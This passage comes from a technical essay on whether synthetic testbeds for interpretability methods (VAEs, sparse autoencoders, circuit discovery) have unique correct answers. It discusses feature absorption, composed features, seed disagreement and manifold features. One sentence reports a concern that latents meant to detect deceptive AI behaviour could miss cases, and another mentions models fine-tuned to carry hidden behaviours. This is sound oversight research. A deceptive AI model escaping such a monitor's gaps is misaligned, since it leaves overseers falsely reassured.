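| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The result was clearer on Shapes3D, where all four VAEs lost more than half their score on the altered images and none lost anything from noise. PCL was unaffected, so the factors could still be recovered. Retuning the methods on Shapes3D did not help much, except at settings so strict that the network switched off some of the coordinates it needed. On dSprites, noise lowered FactorVAE's score more than the alteration did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images differ so little that noise hides the weaker factors, such as orientation.

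Zietlow and colleagues designed the alteration against a trained β-VAE, so it is close to a worst case. It shows that these methods relied on a convenient structure in the images, but they leave open how often real images lack that structure.

Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, found a second convenience in the standard datasets, which is that the pixel distance between images tends to follow the factors. For example, moving a white square eight pixels wide sideways by one pixel changes 16 pixels, and moving it by two changes 32, so the number of changed pixels shows how far it moved. A VAE adds noise to each image's coordinates, so its decoder sometimes reconstructs a different image. The error is smaller if images with similar coordinates look alike, so training arranges the images by pixel distance, and therefore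 tends to arrange them by the factors too. The dSprites dataset was deliberately built with the smallest steps that still changed the image, which probably strengthened the effect.

If the square moves only in jumps of eight pixels, the images for any two positions differ in 128 pixels, so the reconstruction error no longer depends on how far apart the positions are. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset with this property, and VAEs failed to disentangle its factors, although a person would see them immediately. When the researchers changed the reconstruction loss so that distances reflected the factors again, disentanglement recovered. Pixel distances account for the order of values along a factor, but not for the choice of axes, because rotating a representation leaves all its distances the same. The independent noise accounts for that choice.

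### Correlated factors and real photographs

A dataset with every combination of factors exactly once is also unrealistic because real factors are often correlated. Tall people tend to have large feet, so a realistic set of photographs would contain few short people with very large feet. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on versions of the standard datasets in which two factors were correlated.

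They first proved that, under certain conditions, a VAE fits data with correlated factors less well if it separates the factors than if it mixes them. A VAE assumes that its coordinates are independent, so if it had separate coordinates for height and foot length, it would generate every combination of the two, including those that hardly ever occur. In the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which assumes independent factors, infinitely many other solutions fit the data as well as the disentangled one.

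The experimental results were consistent with this, although the size of the effect varied. On Shapes3D, the researchers correlated the object's size with its orientation and used an entanglement score to measure how hard the two were to separate. The score was 0.08 without correlation and 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09. On dSprites, the entanglement score rose only from 0.11 to 0.17. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate often followed the trend shared by the two factors, and another followed the deviations from it. The standard scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

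A little extra information greatly improved disentanglement. Träuble and colleagues used labels for the two factors on only 100 images to correct a trained model, reducing its entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even when the factors were strongly correlated.

None of these experiments compared photographs with renderings of the same scene. Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a robotic arm inside a closed box and photographed it holding 3D-printed objects in over a million combinations of seven factors. They also made two rendered versions of the scene, one crude and one so realistic that its images were hard to tell from photographs. They then trained 270 models with the same six methods as the other 2019 study.

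Models trained on renderings did poorly on photographs. Those trained on crude renderings could not reconstruct the photographs at all, while those trained on realistic ones usually got the background, the camera height and the position of the arm right, but often not the object. The choice of method and settings transferred much better. The method and settings that did best on realistic renderings beat a random choice on photographs 72% of the time, and those that did best on crude renderings did so 78% of the time. With only three seeds per setting, the gap may be noise, but both figures are well above the 54.9% that Locatello and colleagues found when they changed both the dataset and the score, probably because the renderings and the photographs shared the same scene and factors. Synthetic data that copy the target closely may therefore be useful for choosing a method, even when models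 trained on them do poorly on real data.

### What sparsity changes

The rotation argument doesn't apply to SAEs, at least in simple cases, because they are built on the assumption that features are sparse. Suppose two perpendicular features each occur on 10% of inputs, independently and with strength 1. A dictionary with the two true directions uses 0.20 latents per input on average. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees also reconstructs the inputs perfectly, but it needs two latents when one feature occurs alone and one when both occur, so its L0 is 0.37. Its L1 penalty is also higher, at 0.27 against 0.20. The sparsity term therefore favours the true directions. No penalty on the coordinates could distinguish the true directions from rotated ones for the two Gaussian factors, because the rotated coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

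This fits an older result in independent component analysis, which Locatello and colleagues cite. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources, one can recover the sources. Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian, and an SAE's decoder is linear. But this advantage has limits. In the example, the rotated dictionary would have the lower L0 if the features occurred together more often than apart. When there are more features than dimensions, as in superposition, there is a unique solution only under further conditions on how many features are active at once and how similar their directions are.

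Training may also fail to find the answer even when an assumption makes it unique. SlowVAE assumes a kind of sparsity over time, where most factors change little from one image to the next, and its designers had proved that this assumption makes the factors identifiable. But its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13 when Zietlow and colleagues altered the images. They concluded that SlowVAE relied more on the local structure of the images than on this sparsity. An SAE could similarly recover planted features partly because of some convenient property of the generator.

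Choosing a model without labels is difficult for SAEs in almost the same way, as the Conjecture researchers noted about their sparsity penalty. SAEs also use squared error, as VAEs do, which gives little weight to small differences. Gondal and colleagues noticed that their better models separated camera height and background colour, which change many pixels, but confused olive with brown and pyramids with cones. An SAE may likewise miss a feature that contributes little to the activations, even if the network relies on it heavily.

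Researchers could adapt the altered-image experiment to SAEs by adding a small vector to each synthetic activation. Each vector would depend on the features present and be designed to favour a wrong dictionary. Researchers would compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same size. They would also need a method that still recovers the features from the altered activations, as PCL did in the image experiment, to show that the features remained recoverable.

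## Can more than one answer be right?

A sparsity penalty can single out the planted directions when features occur independently. But when some features occur only alongside others, a different set of directions may reconstruct the data equally well with fewer active latents. An SAE that finds this set will score lower when compared with the planted directions, even though it has done what its training rewards.

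Some differences between answers are harmless. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's latents does not change what it computes, provided the encoder and decoder are shuffled in the same way. One-to-one matching already ignores the order of the latents. Scale is harmless too, because doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The standard training recipe fixes the scale by setting every decoder column's length to 1.

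The MCC ignores sign because it uses absolute cosines, which makes sense for methods whose coefficients can be negative. But an SAE's latent activations can't be negative, so a latent pointing directly away from a planted feature could never add that feature to a reconstruction. The MCC would still count it as a perfect match.

A difference matters when it changes which inputs a latent responds to, or what one would expect to happen on removing it.

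### A parent and its child

Let the direction $a$ stand for "starts with S" and the direction $b$ for "is the word *short*". The child, $b$, never occurs without its parent, $a$. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If $a$ occurs on 20% of inputs and $b$ on 5%, always with strength 1, then 80% of inputs are zero, 15% are $a$, and 5% are $a + b$.

The planted dictionary $\{a, b\}$ needs one latent for $a$ and two for $a + b$, so its L0 is $0.15 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.25$. Now replace $b$ with $c = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The input $a + b$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,c$, so one latent is enough for it, and the L0 falls to 0.20. An ordinary SAE encoder can produce the right activations:

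$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((a - b)^\top x\big), \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\, b^\top x\big)$$

For the input $a$ these are 1 and 0, and for $a + b$ they are 0 and $\sqrt{2}$. The table adds a third dictionary, the planted one rotated by 45 degrees. All three reconstruct every input perfectly.

| Dictionary | L0 | L1 penalty | Mean matched cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ (planted) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
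| $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Sparsity rules out the third dictionary but favours the second over the planted one. If the strengths of $a$ and $b$ were not fixed but varied independently as $x$ and $y$, most mixed inputs would no longer lie along $c$, and the second dictionary would need two latents for them, like the planted one. The second dictionary's L1 penalty would still be lower, at $x + 0.41y$ against $x + y$, as long as the child was no stronger than the parent.

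In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features (the child) fired only together with the common one (the parent), still on 5% of inputs, the SAE learned the sum of their two directions for the child, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

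They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. One latent responded to most words starting with S, detecting them with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. To test which latents affected the model's answer, the researchers prompted it for the word's first letter and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. They then took out only that latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. With that component gone, removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

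The component was easy to overlook because the latent's cosine with the probe direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably underestimated how often it occurs, because they counted only cases in which the main latent did not fire at all and one other latent clearly dominated.

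### An error or an equivalent answer?

Absorption is arguably an equivalent answer, because another generator could have produced the same data. It would choose between nothing (80%), $a$ with strength 1 (15%) and $c$ with strength $\sqrt{2}$ (5%), and never use $b$. Its answer key would list $a$ and $c$, so the SAE with absorption would score 1 and an SAE that found $a$ and $b$ would score 0.85. As with the two generators of identical images, the data alone can't show which key is correct.

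When a parent has many children, the data do contain a hint in favor of listing the parent separately. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular children of the same parent $a$, their absorbed directions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, since both contain $a$. Only a dictionary that lists the parent separately explains this overlap. But an SAE's loss doesn't reward explaining overlaps between its directions.

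For a user, absorption can still be a serious error. In the example, the parent is present in 20% of inputs but its latent fires on only 15%, a recall of 0.75, and the latent's typical examples don't reveal the gap. Chanin and colleagues worry about latents meant to track deceptive behaviour, where a monitor that misses particular cases would give false reassurance.

The Gemma experiment supports the user's side. For spelling, the model used the same direction on "short" that the probe had found across S words. Treating "starts with S" as a separate feature therefore describes the model better than treating "short" as indivisible, at least for this task. Sampled activations can't provide this kind of evidence, so the only reason to prefer $\{a, b\}$ there is that the builder wrote the generator that way.

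This affects SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 10,880 of the features in hierarchies. A child feature can fire only with its parent, so absorption lowers an SAE's MCC. Penalising absorption is reasonable if users want latents that fire whenever the parent is present, but the scores then depend on this preference as well as on the SAE's ability to find structure.

Changing the training objective can select the planted answer. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the input several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the first. Suppose the first group in the example contains only the latent for $a$. If that latent fires on $a + b$, it leaves $b$ unexplained, and the average error of this first reconstruction is 0.05. With absorption, the latent does not fire on $a + b$, and the error is 0.10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that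 Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly.

### Red triangles

Features can also merge when neither depends on the other. Suppose every input is a coloured shape, such as a red triangle. A dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two active latents per input, while a dictionary with a latent for each combination needs only one.

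*Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the smallest such case, with two "colours" and two "shapes". The researchers trained a toy superposition model to store these four features in two dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. The toy model placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which correspond to combinations of one colour and one shape. The researchers concluded that SAEs learn composed features instead of true ones.

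Readers of the post disputed this. In the first dataset, the colour and the shape always had the same strength, so every activation lay exactly on a diagonal. If both have strength $A$, one diagonal latent represents the input with an activation of $1.41A$, while the planted latents need two activations of $A$. Anders agreed that the true features of this dataset were not the intended ones.

In the second dataset, the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so the activations filled a square evenly. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. The L1 penalty explains this better than one reader's suggestion that the diagonals are the directions of greatest variance. With perfect reconstruction, the penalty averages 1 for the planted directions and 0.94 for the diagonals, while a uniform square has the same variance in every direction. Unlike the first dataset, this one contains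 evidence for the planted axes, because the coordinates are independent only along them. A method that looked for independence could therefore find the planted features, but one that minimises L1 would not.

In a third version, 75% of inputs contained just one feature. The planted directions then have the lower penalty, 0.63 against 0.77, so the composed answer is no longer equally good. SAEs found the planted features more often but still not reliably. This looks like a training failure, and another reader had noticed that even in the first dataset many SAEs didn't reach the lowest loss they could have. SAEs trained on the three datasets misplaced directions in similar-looking ways but for different reasons. Comparing the loss of the planted dictionary with that of the learned one is enough to tell a training failure from the other two causes.

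### Dictionaries that disagree

Researchers can compare SAEs with each other even without planted features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose members can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

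One test of completeness involved moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. Adding latents of this kind tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely. Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

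"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to test whether those latents could be divided. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to science, fame and Germany. Given the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component of its own.

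Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. In the coloured-shapes example, with three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, but one with nine can give every combination its own latent and halve its L0. The larger SAE may reconstruct and compress better while matching the six planted features less closely.

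SAEs of the same size also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and the decoder both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear, high-scoring explanations.

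Absorption is probably not the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Sparser codes and longer training both increase absorption, but in these experiments they also increased agreement. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and earlier work on smaller L1-trained SAEs reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

It would be a mistake to read 30% agreement as proof that many different answers are equally right. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and some of those optima may simply be worse. SAEs that are too small can also be right and still disagree. If two SAEs each had room for only a quarter of the planted features and perfectly recovered a random selection, they would share only about a quarter of their latents. The Pythia results fit this partly. The latents that fired most often tended to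 be shared by all nine SAEs, and the rarest tended to belong to only one, although many unshared latents fired fairly often. (When features are correlated, an SAE that is too small can also mix them, a problem known as feature hedging.)

### How many circuits explain one small network?

Circuits have a similar problem, and in a small enough network researchers can count the alternative explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations using the two strategies common in circuit research.

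The first strategy finds the circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit might implement. One neuron can fit several gates. If its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when only one is true and 0.9 when both are true, then a threshold of 0.2 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 0.6 makes it an AND gate. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer, or about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

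The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Researchers map each variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons, copy those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

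The totals overstate how many fundamentally different explanations there are, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. But the two algorithms use different intermediate steps, and the intervention test accepted both. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The number fell when the researchers trained the network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four, presumably because this left less spare capacity.

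In a testbed with a known circuit, a method could therefore return a valid circuit that isn't in the answer key. Méloux and colleagues studied trained networks, and the number of valid circuits could be very different in compiled ones. Counting the valid circuits in a compiled transformer would show how serious the risk is there.

The mappings in that study assigned variables to groups of neurons. Other researchers first transform the activations, because a variable may lie along a direction that no single neuron represents. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this transformation can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak conditions. The conditions are roughly that different inputs produce different activations, and that the later layers can produce every possible answer from some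 activation.

If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough transformation can itself identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and store the result in a separate coordinate. After an intervention on that coordinate, the transformation can map back to an activation that produces the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". They couldn't do this, but interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100% with non-linear transformations. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the transformation provides some information. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to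 allow. Allowing only linear transformations avoids the trivial result, but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly.

### The planted cause and the one the model uses

An answer key can also describe the data correctly but the model incorrectly. Researchers who study graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of connected points, found this problem in a popular synthetic test. The test's builder attaches small patterns to a random graph, such as a "house" made of a square and a triangle, and the model learns to recognise points that belong to these patterns. An explanation method should then highlight the house.

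But a model can recognise a house from only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. A method that highlighted only the triangle could therefore describe the model accurately and still score lower. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a poorly trained model may rely on something other than the house, and that in some benchmarks, picking random points or connections is enough to recover the ground-truth explanation.

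The gap does not necessarily change which method looks best. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations on three datasets, both by comparing them with the planted answer and by testing whether they were necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. The two scores were highly correlated. This supports using the planted answer to rank methods on those datasets, though it could still be wrong for some individual predictions.

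In any testbed that trains a network, the answer key can differ from what the network learned. A toy superposition model trained on dense inputs drops its less important features, so a key listing them all would be wrong about that network. With planted behaviours, the key describes what the builder intended to teach. A model trained to favour Italian food might have learned a broader enthusiasm for Italy, and an investigator who reported this would describe the model more accurately than the key does. Unaltered compiled transformers and sampled activations avoid this problem.

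### Scoring when several answers fit

Before using a testbed, its builder can search for rival answers. In a very small network, the search can be exhaustive. For a dictionary, the builder can construct likely rivals, such as the absorbed version of each parent-child pair, and compute the loss of each. A simpler test is to start an SAE at the planted directions and continue training. If the SAE moves away from them and its loss falls, another answer has a lower loss than the planted one, so a low recovery score is weak evidence that the SAE was poorly optimised.

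When more than one answer is right, the score can count a match to any of them. In the parent-and-child example, counting a latent as correct if it matches either $b$ or $c$ would raise the absorbed dictionary's score from 0.85 to 1. Accepting more answers also makes chance matches more likely, so a random baseline should be scored by the same rule. The rule can be too lenient. Checking only whether the learned directions span the right plane would admit the absorbed dictionary, but also the rotated one, which is less sparse than either of the acceptable answers. Reporting the strict and lenient scores together shows how much of the shortfall comes from ambiguity. The parent's recall of 0.75 should be reported too, because it matters to anyone who needs a reliable detector for the parent, whichever answer is right.

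If the testbed contains a working network, interventions can rule out more candidates. One can remove the $a$ component from $a + b$ and see whether the network loses only the parent's effect. The result needs some caution because $b$ alone never occurs in the data, and the network may respond to it unusually. Several answers may also remain after intervention, as with the 159 perfect mappings for XOR. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable when an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. They compare it to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. A benchmark based on this view would score a circuit by its predictions on new inputs and new interventions, so it would not need a unique circuit as its answer key.

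## What if the generator and the method share an assumption?

A testbed can have a single right answer and no unintended shortcut and still be too easy for a method, because the generator and the method share an assumption. Simulated causal graphs had a different problem. Methods could score well on them by sorting variables by variance, which isn't causal reasoning, so high scores didn't reflect the skill they were supposed to measure. An SAE that recovers planted directions has done what its designers say it does, but on data generated to fit its assumptions. Its score can't show whether a language model's activations fit them too.

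Researchers who work on inverse problems call this the "inverse crime". An inverse problem is to infer hidden causes from measurements, such as the electrical conductivity of tissue from voltages on the skin. Making synthetic measurements requires a model of how the causes produce them, and the reconstruction method usually contains such a model too. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines the crime as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients for both. The researchers who coined the term warned that this makes the inversion trivial and wanted the two models to have "no connection", a judgement that Wirgin questions. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of conductivity imaging, treats data from the method's own model as a natural first test, because failure points to a fault in the program. For later tests it recommends an independent model, or at least a much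 finer computational grid.

### The same formula twice

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of sampled activations, generates each activation as

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

The decoder of an SAE, written out latent by latent, is

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} f_j w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Apart from notation, the generator and the SAE's decoder are the same model. Each adds a constant to a sum of fixed directions of length 1, scaled by coefficients that are never negative and mostly zero. An SAE with enough latents could copy the planted directions and reproduce every activation exactly, provided its encoder computed the right coefficients.

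Sometimes the SAE's settings also match the generator's. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes synthetic data in which exactly five of 100 features are active on each input. By default, the SAE also has 100 latents and keeps five active, but nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active on each input.

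Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by recommending 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features. Their test is also nontrivial because the encoder has to distinguish each feature from the interference of the others, and the generator doesn't separate them in advance. The best SAE they trained detected features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear encoder could read most of the information.

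Only some of the other testbeds build in the assumption that representations are linear. In a toy superposition model, the hidden layer is $h = Wx$, which is a sum of fixed directions whatever the network learns. Tracr gives every variable its own linear subspace. Builders who fine-tune a language model to have a hidden behaviour don't build in this assumption, because they don't choose how the model represents the behaviour.

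### What failure shows and success does not

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that SynthSAEBench contains exactly the kind of sparse linear features that SAEs were designed for, and they defend the benchmark on that basis. They argue that an SAE that fails even there is unlikely to succeed on a real model, which makes the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test".

Both premises are fair for standard SAEs, but the conclusion also requires real activations to be at least as difficult as synthetic ones in every respect that matters, including overlap between features as well as linearity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their synthetic features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B. But they also calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap less than this in a model with 6,000 dimensions.

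The noise on a single input also depends on how many features are active. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the other 33 add noise of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{33}{768}} \approx 0.21$$

times a typical feature's strength. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same number of active features would give only 0.12. It would take about 100 active features to bring the noise back to 0.21, and nobody knows whether Gemma has more or fewer than that. An SAE that failed on the benchmark only because of this noise could therefore work better on a real model. Failure is more informative if it persists when researchers reduce the overlap.

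The defence also doesn't cover methods designed for other kinds of features. A method designed to find curves might do badly on data that contain none, but still suit a language model that has many.

Success on a benchmark that shares the method's assumption doesn't support any conclusion about real models. Failure under favourable conditions suggests failure under worse ones, but passing an easy test doesn't imply passing a hard one. If a language model's features are curved, an SAE with a perfect score on SynthSAEBench could still misdescribe them.

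Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge much of this. They write that some concepts may not be represented as linear directions, and that there may be "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks "that we have not thought to ...". They also say they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap. This uncertainty also weakens the lower-bound argument, because its missing premise depends on those settings.

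Elsewhere they conclude more than their results support. They argue that because SAEs fall short even when the linear representation hypothesis holds perfectly, the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis. The results do show that SAEs have a problem of their own. But a language model could also have non-linear features, and then both problems would limit what an SAE finds.

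### Reproducing known patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's second argument is that the benchmark reproduces five patterns already known from SAEs on language models. They take this to show that performance on the benchmark transfers to real models.

Such a match is weaker evidence that the benchmark is realistic if an unrealistic benchmark would be likely to produce it too. One of the patterns is that letting more latents fire increases recall and reduces precision, which happens with almost any detector as it becomes more permissive. Another is that SAE latents are worse detectors than classifiers trained on labels, which one would also expect on most data.

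Some of the patterns are more specific, such as Matryoshka SAEs finding features well despite reconstructing activations poorly. But earlier work had already traced SAE failures to hierarchy and correlation, and the builders included both. They say they chose a configuration large enough "to elicit realistic SAE training dynamics", so they had at least some known behaviour in mind. They also tuned the training settings of JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents fire only above a learned threshold, to improve their performance on synthetic data, and one of the five patterns is that these SAEs do about as well as a leading variant of TopK. However, the main pattern survived changes to several of the benchmark's settings, so it doesn't seem to depend on one lucky choice.

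A pattern that researchers saw first in the synthetic data and later confirmed in language models would be stronger evidence. One candidate already comes from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one after another. As the planted features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but recovered the features less well.

### What each type of autoencoder takes for granted

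Different SAE encoders rest on different assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these from where in activation space a latent can fire. A ReLU latent fires when $w^\top x + b > 0$, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU.

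A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the highest scores on each input. If we ignore the constant terms, doubling an activation vector doubles every score and leaves the same latents selected, so TopK distinguishes concepts by angle and not by length. Because k is the same for every input, TopK suits concepts that are all equally complex.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin, where a straight line could separate them from the others, and some too near the origin to be separated this way. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. In 128 dimensions, they made five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number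 of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. A number low enough to suit the 6-dimensional cluster was therefore far too low for the 126-dimensional one. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

The researchers then designed an SAE without these two restrictions, called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype $p_j$, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder compares the input's distances to all the prototypes:

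$$f = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, \delta), \qquad \delta_j = \|x - p_j\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax turns these values into weights that add up to 1 and gives zero weight to prototypes that are too far away. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the near and the distant cluster.

This success has the same weakness as an SAE's success on sparse sums. Compact clusters are ideal for a method that measures distances to points. Each input belongs to only one cluster, so the data contain none of the sums of features that ordinary SAEs are designed for. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by distance, and that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts.

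The experiments on trained networks are better evidence, because those activations weren't generated to suit SpaDE. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU did less well. In the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most specific latents for all ten image classes. But parts of speech are also mutually exclusive, as are image classes, so these results don't show how well SpaDE works when many features are present at once.

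### Features that are not single directions

SynthSAEBench and SAEs most fully share the assumption that each feature is one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines an exception as a feature with several dimensions that isn't reducible. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, so a location feature could split into two. A circle can't be split, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values.

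They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and inspecting the activations that each group reconstructs. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation's position on the circle to another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

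Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them.

An SAE can represent a circle in more than one way. Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, reproduce every point exactly, but most points need two of them. Alternatively, $n$ latents can be spaced evenly around the circle, with one active at a time. Each then covers an arc that extends an angle $\kappa = \pi/n$ to either side, and the share of the variance it fails to reproduce is the average of $\sin^2\theta$ over that arc:

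$$\epsilon(\kappa) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2\kappa}{4\kappa}$$

The error is 5% with eight latents and 1.3% with 16. An SAE can therefore keep reducing its error by adding latents, without having more of them active at once. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this effect, known as tiling. A researcher who inspected the latents one by one would see many narrow detectors and might never notice the circle.

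In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built a generator with such features. They replaced each fixed direction with a manifold, a smooth curve or surface, and made each activation the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual linear generator. They planted 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. For each manifold, they measured how much of its variance a small group of latents could reproduce. The group had one latent per dimension the manifold spans.

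The groups did best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer, the SAE used unrelated latents for different parts of a manifold, and with many more, redundant latents overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues applied the same measure to Llama 3.1 8B, using curves for concepts such as years and temperature. On average across five types of SAE, explained variance kept rising as the number of latents grew well beyond the number of dimensions each curve spans. This resembles the overlapping regime in the synthetic data, although they chose concepts they expected to vary continuously.

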